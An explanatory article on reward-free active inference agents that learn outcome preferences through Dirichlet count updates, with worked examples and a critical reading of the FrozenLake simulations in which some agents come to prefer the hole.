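# Learning outcome preferences by counting: Dirichlet updates in reward-free active inference agents

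## What is an active inference agent, and what are its preferences?

Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, simulated agents on a small frozen-lake grid, gave them no reward or goal, and let them form preferences from whatever they encountered. Some agents fell into a hole early, kept falling into it, and came to prefer it.

Active inference, the framework behind those agents, treats perception, learning and action as one problem of probabilistic inference. It came from theoretical neuroscience, where Karl Friston is its best-known proponent, and engineers have since taken an interest. *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (Hashash, Thomas et al., 2026) proposes it for robots and autonomous vehicles and tests it on a simulated driving task. An active inference agent uses a model of its surroundings to work out what situation it is in, then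 acts to bring about the outcomes it considers probable for itself. Those outcomes are its preferences. A designer normally sets them by hand, but the hole-seeking agents started with none and learned them by counting.

### The parts of the model

In the discrete version of the framework, time runs in steps, and there are finitely many possible states, outcomes and actions. At each step the world is in a hidden state s, the agent receives an outcome o, and it takes an action u. This is called a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

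van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, work through a standard example, the T-maze. The agent starts at the centre. One arm of the maze holds a reward and the other a loss, and a cue at a fourth location shows which arm is which. A hidden state combines the agent's location with the side the reward is on, which makes eight states. An outcome combines the location the agent sees, a result (reward, no reward or loss) and a cue reading.

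| Symbol | Meaning | In the T-maze |
|---|---|---|
| A, likelihood | P(o given s): how probable each outcome is in each hidden state | In the arm with the reward, "reward" has probability 0.98; the cue is exact at the cue location and a coin flip elsewhere |
| B, transitions | P(next s given s and u), one matrix for each action | Every move succeeds, but an agent that enters an arm stays there |
| C, preferences | A probability distribution over outcomes | Reward, no reward and loss in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 |
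| D, initial-state prior | P(s) before the first outcome | All states equally probable |
| π, policy | A sequence of actions | Go to the cue, then to the left arm |

A, B and D describe the world as the agent takes it to be. C is the probability distribution the agent uses as a target, and van Oostrum and colleagues keep it formally separate from the rest of the model. A and B can imply that a loss is almost certain while C gives losses very little probability. Writers on active inference call both kinds of distribution "beliefs" or "priors", using "belief" to mean any probability distribution that the agent stores.

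### Inferring the state

The agent never sees s, so it has to infer s from outcomes, and it does this by minimising a quantity called variational free energy. Let Q(s) be its current belief about the hidden state. Then

F = D_KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s given o)] − ln P(o).

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The last term, −ln P(o), is the surprise of the outcome, which is large when the model gave that outcome a low probability. Computing the surprise directly means summing over every hidden state that could have produced the outcome, which soon becomes impossible in large models. The agent can instead compute F in an equivalent form, as complexity (how far Q has moved from the prior belief) minus accuracy (how well Q explains the outcome). Since the divergence cannot be negative, F is never below the surprise,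 and adjusting Q to lower F moves Q towards the correct Bayesian answer. In a model as small as the T-maze, the agent can apply Bayes' rule directly. It gives each side a probability of one half before it reads the cue, and it is certain afterwards. The agent does not use C when it updates these beliefs.

### Scoring a policy

Preferences enter when the agent looks ahead. It scores each policy by its expected free energy, G, which adds up the following expression over the coming time steps:

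G(π) = − E[ D_KL( Q(s given o, π) ‖ Q(s given π) ) ] − E[ ln P(o given C) ].

E is the average over the outcomes the agent predicts under the policy. The expression inside the first average is the epistemic value, which measures how much the next outcome would shift the agent's belief about the hidden state. For the first visit to the cue location, it is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), because the cue settles a question with two equally likely answers. Waiting at the centre has an epistemic value of zero. The second average is the extrinsic value, the log preference the agent expects to obtain. Both terms have a minus sign, so a lower G means a better policy.

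An agent that is still learning A or B can gain information about them as well as about the current state. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) adds two "novelty" terms that lower G for policies expected to yield information about the likelihood or the transitions.

G can also be written as ambiguity plus risk, and van Oostrum and colleagues prove that this form equals the first. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about outcomes that would remain if the agent knew the state. Risk is the divergence between the outcomes the agent expects from the policy and the outcomes C favours. The risk term shows more clearly than the first formula that the agent is trying to match a distribution. Sajid and colleagues write that a pure reward maximiser would spend all its time in the best state, while an active inference agent has reason to spend time in states in proportion to how much it prefers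 their outcomes.

The probability of choosing a policy is then a softmax of its score:

P(π) = exp(−γG(π)) / Σ exp(−γG(π′)),

where the sum runs over all the policies under consideration. The policy precision γ sets how strongly differences in G count. At γ = 0 the agent picks at random, and as γ grows it settles on the policy with the lowest G. Sajid and colleagues write it as a temperature, 1/γ, which the agent can itself infer, and many papers leave it out, which amounts to γ = 1. Having drawn a policy, the agent typically carries out only the first action and plans afresh at the next step. There are variants. Agents that do not know their own past actions also weigh each policy by how well it explains the outcomes so far, and some implementations add up the probabilities of all policies that begin with the same action and take the action with the largest total.

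### From a log preference to a choice

Suppose an agent has two policies, one that always leads to a warm room and one that always leads to a cold room, and C gives "warm" a probability of 0.8 and "cold" 0.2. The agent learns nothing in either room, so the epistemic value is zero and G is just the negative log preference: −ln 0.8 = 0.22 for the warm room and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 for the cold one. With γ = 1, the softmax undoes the logarithm and the agent chooses the warm room with probability 0.8. This probability rises to 0.996 with γ = 4 and falls to 0.67 with γ = 0.5. In general, the odds of choosing the warm room are the odds of "warm" in C raised to the power γ.

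Suppose the cold room also contains a notice that answers a yes-or-no question, and the agent considers both answers equally likely. Reading the notice would give the agent 0.69 nats of information. A nat of information counts as much as a nat of log preference, so G for the cold room falls by 0.69 to 0.92, and the odds in favour of warmth drop from 4:1 to 2:1.

An agent with mild preferences therefore often chooses a worse move even when it knows which is best. Suppose the T-maze agent has read the cue and has one move left. If we treat the 0.98 as certainty, one of its four possible moves leads to a reward, one to a loss and two to no reward. Under the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, it heads for the reward only three times in eight. Designers who want a task done make C much steeper. In their hand-set version of the frozen lake, Sajid and colleagues gave the goal +4 nats and the hole −4, a difference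 of 8 nats, or odds of about 3,000 to 1.

### Rewards written as preferences

Those nats look a good deal like rewards, and mathematically they are. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, start from an ordinary reward R(s) for each state and define the preference distribution as

C(s) ∝ exp(βR(s)), so that ln C(s) = βR(s) + constant.

The constant is the same for every state, so it cancels in the softmax. The number β sets how strongly the agent is drawn to reward. The formula works for outcomes as well as states, and it can be inverted to find rewards that produce given preferences. For example, at β = 1, rewards of 1.10, 0.69 and 0 produce the T-maze ratio of 3 : 2 : 1. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) still uses this convention, introducing preferences as exponentiated rewards.

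Agents with the same target can still behave differently. Da Costa and colleagues proved that, as β grows without limit, the action sequence with the lowest G also earns the most expected reward, provided the agent knows the transitions. But the standard softmax scheme is guaranteed to pick reward-maximising actions only when it plans a single step ahead. Over longer horizons, it gives some weight to every continuation of an action, including poor ones that the agent would reject when it reached that point. A recursive variant called sophisticated inference assumes that the agent will choose well at later steps, and it recovers the reward-maximising plan over any finite horizon.

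In small tasks, the gap between active inference agents and reward-maximising agents can be negligible. Sajid and colleagues turned rewards of 100 for the goal and −100 for the hole into preferences and compared their agent with a Bayesian reinforcement learner, a reward-maximising agent that tracks its own uncertainty. The average scores were 99.5 and 99.8 out of 100, and both agents took about three moves.

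Writing C by hand is therefore much like writing a reward function, as Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) point out in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*. Their experiment shows that the choice of C affects what agents learn as well as where they go. They trained agents to cross a 3×3 grid from corner to corner, with ten agents for each of four versions of C, here defined over states. The preferences were either "hard", with nearly all the probability on one square, or "soft", spread out by distance from the target, and they included either an intermediate target for every step or only the final one. With hard preferences and intermediate targets, every agent reached the corner from the eighth episode onwards. Agents with only the final target kept making mistakes through all 200 episodes, but they discovered all six shortest routes and learned more about how the grid worked.

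### What "reward-free" leaves out

An agent is reward-free when neither the designer nor the environment marks any outcome as good or bad. In the model, this means C starts flat, with the same probability for every outcome. Extrinsic value is then equal for all policies, so it doesn't affect which one the agent chooses. In the two-room example, an agent with a flat C goes to the cold room two-thirds of the time, only because of the notice.

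Sajid and colleagues ran such a "null" agent, with preferences fixed at flat, on the frozen lake. It reached the goal in half of the episodes and fell into the hole in the other half. This makes sense because the goal and the hole lie in two known places, so finding either one reveals the other. Once the agent had learned the layout, it had nothing left to find out and its behaviour no longer had a purpose. In a separate comparison without rewards, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, circled until the time limit. The Bayesian reinforcement learner ended up at the goal in about 40% of episodes and the active inference agent in 44%. Such scores are weak evidence of curiosity, since an agent that merely wanders will also reach the goal sometimes.

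A reward-free agent still involves a lot of design. Someone has to choose the categories of outcome, and the agent cannot learn to prefer something it has no category for. In the frozen lake task, the agents still saw a positive, negative or neutral score, and lacked only a built-in preference among these scores.

The null agent also could not change its flat C, and most active inference agents likewise cannot change the C they are given. Torresan and colleagues note that agents in general cannot learn what they should do. They leave the use of a Dirichlet distribution over C to future work, although Sajid and colleagues had already tried this remedy.

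### The Dirichlet distribution

C is a categorical distribution, which is simply a list of probabilities, one for each of K categories, adding up to one. An agent that is to learn C has to represent how unsure it is about the list itself. The Dirichlet distribution does this by assigning a probability density to every possible list:

p(C) ∝ C₁^(c₁−1) × C₂^(c₂−1) × … × C_K^(c_K−1).

Its parameters c₁ to c_K are positive numbers, one for each outcome. They are called preference counts because the agent learns by adding to them as it observes outcomes. The average value of Cᵢ is cᵢ divided by the sum of all the counts. A larger sum concentrates the distribution more tightly around its average.

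With three outcomes, every possible C can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for complete preference for one outcome, and the centre stands for indifference.

| Counts | Average C | Spread of C₁ (standard deviation) | Where the probability lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1), flat | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.24 | Evenly over the whole triangle |
| (10, 10, 10), sharp | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.08 | Bunched around the centre |
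| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), sparse | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.41 | Piled up near the corners |
| (24, 3, 3), sharp and lopsided | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.07 | Bunched towards the first corner |

The top three rows have the same average. An agent that plugs this average into G, the usual shortcut for turning a Dirichlet distribution into a single list of probabilities, would behave identically in all three cases and show no preference. But the sparse agent is nearly certain that it has a strong favourite and doesn't yet know which outcome that is. The sharp agent is nearly certain that it is indifferent, and changing that would take many observations. Sajid and colleagues started their preference counts at 1 for every option, which is the flat case.

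The same distribution is also used for the likelihood. Each column of A lists the outcome probabilities for one hidden state, and an agent learning A keeps a separate set of likelihood counts, written a, for each column.

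## How does counting outcomes change what the agent prefers?

An agent that learns its preferences acts for one episode with its current preferences, adds the outcomes it observed to its preference counts, computes a new C from the counts, and starts the next episode. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) extended this scheme from the 2019 frozen-lake agents to agents that see their surroundings as images, and called the mechanism Pepper. A Pepper agent first learns a model of its world from the results of random actions. The researchers then freeze the model, so any later change in behaviour comes from the counts.

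### One full cycle

```
c ← (1, 1, …, 1)                  one count for each outcome
repeat for each episode:
    C ← c / sum(c)                (or another reading of the counts)
    repeat for each time step:
        infer the hidden state from the latest outcome
        compute G for every policy, using ln C
        choose a policy from the scores and take its first action
        record the new outcome
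    for each recorded outcome i:
        c_i ← c_i + η
```

The last two lines are the whole learning rule. The Pepper paper writes the increment as α·r, where α is the learning rate and r is 1 for the category the agent observed and 0 for the others.

For example, an agent might face three rooms, one warm, one cold and one mild. Once it enters a room, it must stay until the episode ends, and it observes the temperature five times. It already knows the layout, so no room offers any information, and it plans one step ahead.

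With counts of (1, 1, 1), each temperature has a preference of ⅓. G is −ln ⅓ = 1.10 for every room, so the agent chooses at random. If it enters the cold room and observes "cold" five times at a learning rate of 1, the counts become (1, 6, 1) and C becomes (0.125, 0.75, 0.125). At the start of the next episode, G is 0.29 for the cold room and 2.08 for each of the others. Under a softmax, the agent returns to the cold room with probability 0.75 when γ = 1 and above 0.99 when γ = 4.

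The agent prefers cold because it entered the cold room first, not because of anything about the room itself. If it had entered the warm room first, the same arithmetic would have given warmth the 0.75. The rule also can't lower a count, so an agent can't record that an outcome was bad. An outcome becomes less preferred only when the agent meets other outcomes more often.

Each further sighting changes the preference less than the one before. If the agent spends the second episode in the cold room too, the counts become (1, 11, 1) and the preference for cold rises to 0.85. Its lead over the other temperatures was ln 6 = 1.79 nats after the first five sightings, and the next five add only 0.61.

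The agent updates its counts only at the end of an episode, so the outcomes it sees don't change its preferences until the next episode. If it keeps a single list of counts, the update depends only on how many times each outcome occurred, not on the order.

### Why the update is simple addition

Learning a probability distribution from data usually takes more work than this. Bayes' rule requires the agent to multiply its density over possible C's by the probability of what it has just observed. The probability of outcome i under a given C is simply Cᵢ. Multiplying the Dirichlet density by Cᵢ gives

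Cᵢ × C₁^(c₁−1) × … × Cᵢ^(cᵢ−1) × … × C_K^(c_K−1),

in which the exponent of Cᵢ has gone up by one and nothing else has changed. This is again a Dirichlet density, with cᵢ + 1 in place of cᵢ. In the three-room example, the density starts out flat over the whole triangle of possible preferences, and after five sightings of cold it is proportional to the fifth power of the preference for cold.

A prior is conjugate when the updated distribution belongs to the same family as the original. The Dirichlet distribution is the conjugate prior for categorical data, so the agent can store K numbers and discard the rest of its history. According to Sajid and colleagues, any distribution from the exponential family, a large class that includes the normal distribution, would also allow an update in closed form. *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation* (Chen, Benrimoh and colleagues,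 2020) relies on conjugacy for a different set of counts, described below.

Adding 1 to an outcome's count per observation is the exact Bayesian update. Using any other learning rate η amounts to counting each observation η times. The derivation assumes that outcomes are independent draws from C, which is questionable when the agent's own choices help produce them.

### Three ways to turn counts into preferences

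The formula for G uses a log preference for each outcome, but the counts describe a distribution over possible C's. There are three common ways to compute the log preferences from this distribution.

The simplest way to turn the counts into preferences is to take the logarithm of the Dirichlet mean, cᵢ/Σc. This mean is also the probability that a Bayesian observer with these counts would give to seeing outcome i next.

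Another is to take the logarithm first and then average over the agent's uncertainty about C. The result is the expected logarithm,

E[ln Cᵢ] = ψ(cᵢ) − ψ(Σc),

where ψ is the digamma function. For a whole number n, ψ(n) = −0.577 + 1 + ½ + … + 1/(n−1). It closely follows the ordinary logarithm at large values and falls well below it at small ones, so the expected logarithm penalises rarely seen outcomes more heavily. Chen and colleagues use this reading for their counts.

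The last is to draw one C at random from the Dirichlet distribution and act as though it were correct. This is Thompson sampling, which is also used in reinforcement learning to balance exploration against exploitation. The Pepper paper gives the formulas for both averages but uses sampling to compute the preferences that enter G.

For counts of (1, 6, 1), the three readings give the following:

| Reading | Log preference for cold | Log preference for warm or mild | Lead of cold, in nats | Sightings needed for a lead of 8 nats |
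|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the mean | −0.29 | −2.08 | 1.79 | 2,980 |
| Expected logarithm | −0.31 | −2.59 | 2.28 | 1,674 |
| One random sample | Varies | Varies | 2.28 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.35 | 1,674 on average |

The term ψ(Σc) is the same for every outcome, so it cancels when the agent compares policies. If counts start at 1, seeing a single outcome n times gives it a lead of ln(1 + n) under the mean and 1 + ½ + … + 1/n under the expected logarithm. With γ = 1, the agent returns to the cold room with probability 0.83 if it uses the expected logarithm and 0.75 if it uses the mean.

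The last column of the table shows that counted preferences are mild compared with hand-set ones. Under the mean rule, an agent must see one outcome about 2,980 times to prefer it by 8 nats over an outcome it has never seen, which is the gap that Sajid and colleagues set by hand between the goal and the hole. That would take nearly 200 episodes of 15 steps in which the agent saw nothing else. A mild preference can still produce consistent behaviour, because G adds up over the time steps the agent plans for. If the three-room agent looked five steps ahead, its preference of 1.79 nats would count five times, for a total of 8.96 nats. Over the same five steps, a hand-set gap of 8 nats would add up to 40.

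The choice between the mean and the expected logarithm matters most when counts are small. One sighting raises ψ(cᵢ) by exactly 1/cᵢ. If an agent starts with a count of 0.1 for each outcome and uses the expected logarithm, the first outcome it sees gains a lead of 10 nats over the others. With the mean, the lead is ln 11, or about 2.40 nats.

An agent with counts of (1, 1, 1) is indifferent between outcomes under either of the two averages. If it instead samples its preferences from the same counts, it almost always starts out favoring some outcomes over others, with an average gap of 1.39 nats between any two. These initial preferences are arbitrary and change with each draw. The draws become more consistent as the counts grow, and at (1, 6, 1) about 97% of them rank cold first.

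Pepper agents need this randomness because they always take the policy with the lowest G instead of choosing by softmax. With the mean reading, such an agent would return to the cold room every time after a single sighting, because even a small difference in G decides the choice. With sampling, it would return about 61% of the time after one sighting and 97% after five.

### One list of counts, or one for each time step

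So far the agent has kept one count for each outcome, regardless of when it occurs. In the 2019 frozen-lake simulations, Sajid and colleagues instead let preferences depend on time. The counts form a table with a row for each outcome and a column for each time step, and an outcome at step 4 adds only to its count in the fourth column. The agent can then prefer safe ice early in the episode and a different outcome later.

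Preferences set by hand can also vary over time. In the code for their active inference tutorial, Smith, Friston and Whyte give a win at the second time step twice the log preference of a win at the third, which gives the simulated player a reason to win sooner. The code converts each time step's column of preferences into a separate probability distribution, so raising the preference for one outcome lowers the probabilities of the others only at that time step.

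An agent can learn opposite preferences from the same experience under the two arrangements. For example, it might go through five identical 15-step episodes on the frozen lake, with a learning rate of 1 and all counts starting at 1. In each episode, the agent observes a neutral score for five steps and falls into the hole at the sixth. The hole is an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave, so it observes a negative score for the remaining ten steps.

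| | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list, after 1 episode | 11 | 6 | 1 | Negative, 0.61 |
| One list, after 5 episodes | 51 | 26 | 1 | Negative, 0.65 |
| Separate columns, steps 1–5, after 5 episodes | 1 | 6 | 1 | Neutral, 0.75 |
| Separate columns, steps 6–15, after 5 episodes | 6 | 1 | 1 | Negative, 0.75 |

A single list gathers 15 observations in each episode, so it changes quickly, but it combines what the agent sees along the way with what it sees at the end. The agent keeps seeing the negative score twice as often as the neutral one, so its preference for the negative score over the neutral one approaches ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. After five episodes, it is already 0.67 nats. Only the preference for the negative score over the positive one, which the agent never sees, keeps growing.

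A separate column receives one observation per episode. It learns slowly at first, but all its observations are of the same outcome, so that outcome's lead reaches 1.79 nats after five episodes and can grow without limit.

A shorter route would take the agent to the hole at step 4, two steps early. With a single list, this replaces two neutral scores with two negative ones and raises the log preference by 1.35 nats, so the agent has reason to take the shorter route. With separate columns, the same route conflicts with the learned preference for neutral scores at steps 4 and 5 and lowers the log preference by 3.58 nats, so the agent prefers to reach the hole at step 6.

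With a single list, the agent's preferences also depend on whether the episode continues after the agent reaches the hole or the goal. When Sajid and colleagues compared scores across algorithms, each episode ended at that point. In the preference-learning runs, the agent stayed put and kept observing the same outcome until the time limit. If the episode in the example had ended with the fall, the single list would contain one negative score and five neutral ones, its counts would be (2, 6, 1), and the agent would prefer safe ice. In the longer version, it prefers the hole because the simulation keeps recording the hole after the fall, when the agent has nothing left to decide.

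Pepper keeps one running total for each category across all steps. Another version counts inferred hidden states instead of outcomes. With that version, the agent comes to prefer situations it has often been in, including ones that differ only in what the camera shows.

### Preference counts and likelihood counts

An agent that is also learning the likelihood uses each observation twice. The two updates look almost alike:

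- preference counts: cᵢ ← cᵢ + η for the observed outcome i;
- likelihood counts: aᵢⱼ ← aᵢⱼ + η·Q(s = j) for the observed outcome i and every hidden state j.

The likelihood counts record where the agent was when it saw the outcome. If the agent is 60% sure it was on one square and 40% sure it was on another, it divides the observation between the two squares' columns in that proportion. It adds the whole observation to the preference count, wherever it was.

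Likelihood counts change what the agent expects to see in a place, while preference counts change what it tries to see. Sajid and colleagues started every likelihood count at 5 and every preference count at 1, so the preferences change faster. If an agent observes five negative scores on one square and is certain where it is, the likelihood counts for that square go from (5, 5, 5) to (10, 5, 5), and the agent expects a negative score there with probability 0.5. The same five observations raise its preference for negative scores from ⅓ to 0.75.

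The same five observations also have opposing effects on G. As the likelihood counts grow, the agent has less to learn from another visit to the square, so the novelty bonus for going there shrinks. In an example that Smith and colleagues supply with their code, multiplying all the likelihood counts by ten cuts this bonus from 0.505 to 0.0505. Meanwhile, the growing preference count makes the square more attractive. The agent therefore becomes less curious about the square and comes to prefer what it found there.

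### Where the rule came from

Counting was an established way to learn the rest of the model before anyone applied it to preferences. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, put Dirichlet distributions over all the conditional probabilities in the model and interpreted the parameters as the number of times the agent had met each combination of events. They too updated the counts at the end of each trial. By then the agent has usually worked out what happened, so it can assign outcomes to the right hidden state even if the first ones were ambiguous.

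| Counts | What the agent adds up | What they change |
|---|---|---|
| a | Outcomes, separately for each hidden state | What it expects to see in each state |
| b | Moves between hidden states, separately for each action | What it expects its actions to do |
| d | Hidden states at the start of a trial | How it expects a trial to begin |
| e | Policies it has followed | Which policies it favours out of habit |
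| c | Outcomes, whatever the hidden state | What it prefers |

The last row is the later addition. In the 2016 paper, c stands for the counts of state transitions under a habit, and the designers set the preferences by hand, at 3 nats for a reward and −3 for its absence. Pepper uses d for its counts of preferred states, which makes the notation more confusing.

The T-maze simulations in that paper show how counting affects an agent with fixed goals. With the reward always on the same side, the agent checked the cue for about 16 trials, then started going straight to the reward. After 32 trials, the experimenters moved the reward to the other arm. The agent went to the wrong arm four times before it checked the cue again, because its d counts were still higher for the old side.

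Habits are most similar to learned preferences, since both make an agent repeat itself. Chen and colleagues update policy counts by the same rule as preference counts, adding to each the probability that the agent was following that policy. Policy counts add directly to the score of a sequence of actions, while preference counts affect the score through G, which depends on where the agent expects its actions to lead. For example, an agent that prefers the cold room will look for a new route if the old one is blocked.

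Friston and colleagues used a test from animal psychology to separate habits from preferences. They let an agent learn a route to a reward, then changed its preferences by hand so that the neutral outcome became the best one. When they made the change after 16 trials, the agent adapted immediately, but after 48 trials it had formed a habit and kept taking the old route to an outcome it no longer preferred.

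The same paper compares the updates to Hebbian plasticity, the strengthening of a connection between two neurons that are active together. It bases the comparison on the two terms of the expected logarithm. The first, ψ(aᵢⱼ), grows each time outcome i and state j coincide. The second, the digamma of the column's total, weakens every connection in the column as the total grows. Preference counts follow the same pattern. When (1, 1, 1) becomes (1, 6, 1), the log preference for cold rises from −1.5 to −0.31, and those for warm and mild fall from −1.5 to −2.59, although their counts haven't changed.

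Sajid and colleagues repeat the comparison with Hebbian learning for Pepper, where it fits less well. Hebbian learning needs two events that coincide, and a single list of preference counts records only one. With separate columns, the time step could serve as the second event. In either case, the similarity is between equations and is not evidence that brains acquire preferences by counting.

### Software support

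Two software packages for building these agents are SPM, a Matlab toolbox that began in brain imaging, and pymdp, a Python library. SPM can update preference counts, but pymdp has no built-in function for doing so.

SPM's routine for discrete models, spm_MDP_VB_X, accepts preference counts in a field named c. At the end of a trial, it adds the learning rate to the count of each observed outcome. If the counts have a column for each time step, it updates the column for the step at which the outcome was observed. If the modeller supplies only a fixed C, the agent doesn't learn preferences. Smith and colleagues' simplified teaching script reads counts for the likelihood, transitions, initial states and policies, but treats C as fixed.

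*pymdp* (2022) describes the agent's model as a set of categorical and Dirichlet distributions, but the parameter-learning function in the pymdp documentation updates only the counts for A and B. A grid-world tutorial for pymdp has switches for learning A, B and D, and leaves C at zero throughout. To learn preferences with pymdp, users have to keep the preference counts outside the agent, add each episode's outcomes to them and pass the agent a new C before the next episode.

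## What did agents come to prefer in the 3×3 FrozenLake?

FrozenLake is a small game in OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. The player has to cross a frozen lake and fetch a Frisbee without falling through a hole in the ice. Sajid and colleagues cut the lake down to nine squares:

```
1  start     2  ice               3  ice
4  ice       5  ice               6  goal or hole
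7  ice       8  hole or goal      9  ice
```

The agent starts each episode at position 1 and moves left, right, up or down. If it tries to move off the grid, it stays where it is and loses a time step. The Frisbee lies at position 6 and the hole at position 8, or the other way round. The agent can't leave either square once it gets there. An episode lasts at most 15 steps.

At every step the agent observes its position, one of nine, and a score, which is positive at the goal, negative at the hole and neutral everywhere else. Its model has 18 hidden states, one for each combination of the nine locations and the two arrangements of goal and hole.

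The grid is symmetrical about the diagonal from 1 to 9. The goal and the hole are each three moves from the start, with equally many routes to each. Position 9 can only be reached through them, so the agent never gets there. An agent with flat preferences also treats "positive" and "negative" as interchangeable labels. Nothing in the grid or the model favours the goal over the hole, so agents that learn preferences from whatever they happen to encounter should become hole-seekers about as often as goal-seekers.

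### Agents that could not learn preferences

The null agent, whose preferences stayed flat, serves as a baseline. Episodes scored 100 if they ended at the Frisbee and 0 otherwise. Over 200 runs of 500 episodes each, the null agent averaged 50.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 49.70 to 50.35. That is almost the same width as the interval for 100,000 fair coin tosses. In a second version of the task, the researchers swapped the goal and the hole five times during each run. The null agent then averaged 50.22, while an agent with a hand-set preference for the goal averaged 98.90.

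In the reward-shaping experiment, Sajid and colleagues varied the rewards and converted them into preferences. One condition had no rewards. The researchers ran 100 agents of each type for 100 episodes and took the scores of the active inference agent and the Bayesian reinforcement learner as a sign that both kept exploring.

A useful comparison is an agent that picks one of the four moves at random at every step. On this grid, one can calculate exactly how it would do:

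| Agent, without rewards | Episodes that reach the goal | Average number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 44.0% | 8.67 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learner | 39.9% | 9.17 |
| Random moves (calculated) | 39.4% | 9.20 |
| Q-learning | 0% | 15.00 |

The Bayesian reinforcement learner did no better than moving at random. The active inference agent did slightly better, but it needed nearly nine moves on average, while a direct route takes three.

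Sajid and colleagues don't explain why an agent with flat preferences averaged 50 in one experiment and 44 in the other. If it reached the goal and the hole equally often, an average of 50 means every episode ended at one of them, and 44 means about 12% of episodes ran out of time. Sajid and colleagues also argue that the null agent loses its sense of purpose once it knows the layout. Aimless wandering would have pulled its average down towards 39, but the average stayed at 50.

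In another condition, the researchers penalised the hole and left the goal neutral. All three types of agent stayed on the ice for the full 15 steps and scored 0. The two that used a model knew that the hole was at position 6 or 8, so they avoided both squares and never found out which was the hole and which was the goal.

### Exploring without preferences

In the learning experiments, Sajid and colleagues let the agents change their likelihood counts, their preference counts, or both. All counts started flat.

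| What the agent could learn | Starting counts | Runs | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | Likelihood 5 | 15 | Takes new routes from one episode to the next |
| Preferences only | Preferences 1 | 10 for each of two kinds of outcome | Returns to the hole, or returns to the Frisbee |
| Both | Likelihood 5, preferences 1 | 10 | Explores, then goes straight to the hole after 5 episodes |

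In the earlier experiments, the agents had likelihood counts of 100 for the correct outcomes, so they were already nearly certain what they would observe on each square. With a flat count of 5 for every outcome, they had to learn this. An agent could still track its location because it knew where it started and what each move did.

The agents that learned only the likelihood had no reason to prefer one outcome to another, and explored. In the first illustrated episode, the agent went right, right and down to position 6, and stayed there. It took different routes in the next four episodes. Sajid and colleagues describe the routes as non-overlapping, but they can't all have been separate. Every route from the start goes through position 2 or position 4, so at least three of the five must have shared one of those positions.

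This is much better evidence of curiosity than the scores in the reward-free comparison. An agent making random moves would reach position 6 or 8 without revisiting a square or bumping into the edge in fewer than one episode in ten. The illustrated agent did so on its first attempt and then kept finding new routes. However, only eight routes reach either square without a revisit, six of them in three moves and two in five. The five illustrated episodes are too few to show what a curious agent does once it has tried all eight.

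The researchers add that reinforcement learning could not motivate such behaviour, because nothing the agent learns will lead to a reward. They qualify this later in the paper by discussing reinforcement learning methods that give the agent an "intrinsic" reward for information or for outcomes it failed to predict, but they did not test any of these methods on the lake.

### Hole-seekers and Frisbee-seekers

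The agents that learned only preferences already knew how the lake worked. Sajid and colleagues ran them ten times for each of two kinds of outcome. Some agents met the hole first, kept observing the negative score until the episode ended, and went back to the hole in later episodes. Others met the goal, a Frisbee, first and came to prefer it in the same way. Heat maps of the preference counts show a strict preference for the hole at time step 4 in one agent and for the goal at time step 4 in another.

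The researchers describe the hole-seeker as observing its own behaviour and concluding, "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". In the model, this conclusion is a larger number in one row of a table. Early outcomes have a lasting effect because they influence where the agent goes next, and therefore which outcomes it counts.

They regard both types of agent as successes because they define success as learning a consistent set of behaviours and keeping to it, whatever the environment counts as a reward. They accept that hole-seeking would be undesirable in an agent built to fetch the Frisbee. Under this definition, an agent would have failed only if it had kept changing its behaviour. The counting rule makes that unlikely in a lake that never changes, so the experiment was unlikely to produce a failure.

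The researchers don't say what proportion of agents became hole-seekers, and it is unclear whether they arranged for each agent to meet a particular outcome first or sorted the agents afterwards. The symmetry of the grid suggests about half, as does the null agent's average of 50. Ten runs would be too few to check this. If five of ten agents had become hole-seekers, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion would run from about 19% to 81%.

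A third type of agent, which the paper doesn't mention, was also possible. An agent that wandered for its whole first episode would observe 15 neutral scores and nothing else, and would come to prefer the ice. At later steps it would avoid both the goal and the hole, much like the agents in the condition that penalised only the hole. Random moves would produce such an episode 21% of the time. If the null agent's average of 50 is a better guide than random moves, such an episode would almost never happen.

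### Learning the lake and a preference together

An agent that learned both the likelihood and its preferences was curious at first, because it could learn something from every square. Sajid and colleagues report that, after enough episodes, the agent had learned to prefer hiding in the hole and stopped exploring. After five episodes, it went straight there.

The starting counts help to explain why preferences outweighed curiosity. An agent can expect to gain about 0.06 nats of information about the score on its first visit to a square with likelihood counts of (5, 5, 5) for the three scores. If the counts for the position it will observe are flat too, they add about 0.09 nats. Suppose the learning rate is 1 and the agent uses the mean of its preference counts. A single fall into the hole at step 4 then raises the count for a negative score at that step from 1 to 2, which puts that score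 0.69 nats ahead of each of the other two. This lead is more than the agent could learn from three unfamiliar squares. With starting counts of 1 for the likelihood and 5 for preferences, the same fall would give a lead of only 0.18 nats, and the agent could learn more from each square.

How directly the agent heads for the hole also depends on how far ahead it plans. After five falls at step 4, the negative score leads by 1.79 nats at every step from 4 to 15. An agent that plans to the end of the episode would gain about 21 nats by going straight to the hole, while one that plans only three moves ahead would gain 1.79. Only three of the second agent's 64 possible plans would end in the hole, and with a policy precision of 1 it would choose one of them 23% of the time, ignoring any remaining curiosity. The five-episode figure therefore applies to one combination of settings. The researchers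 did not vary the learning rate or the starting counts, so the experiment can't show how much sooner or later an agent with other settings would have settled.

### A preference that depends on the time step

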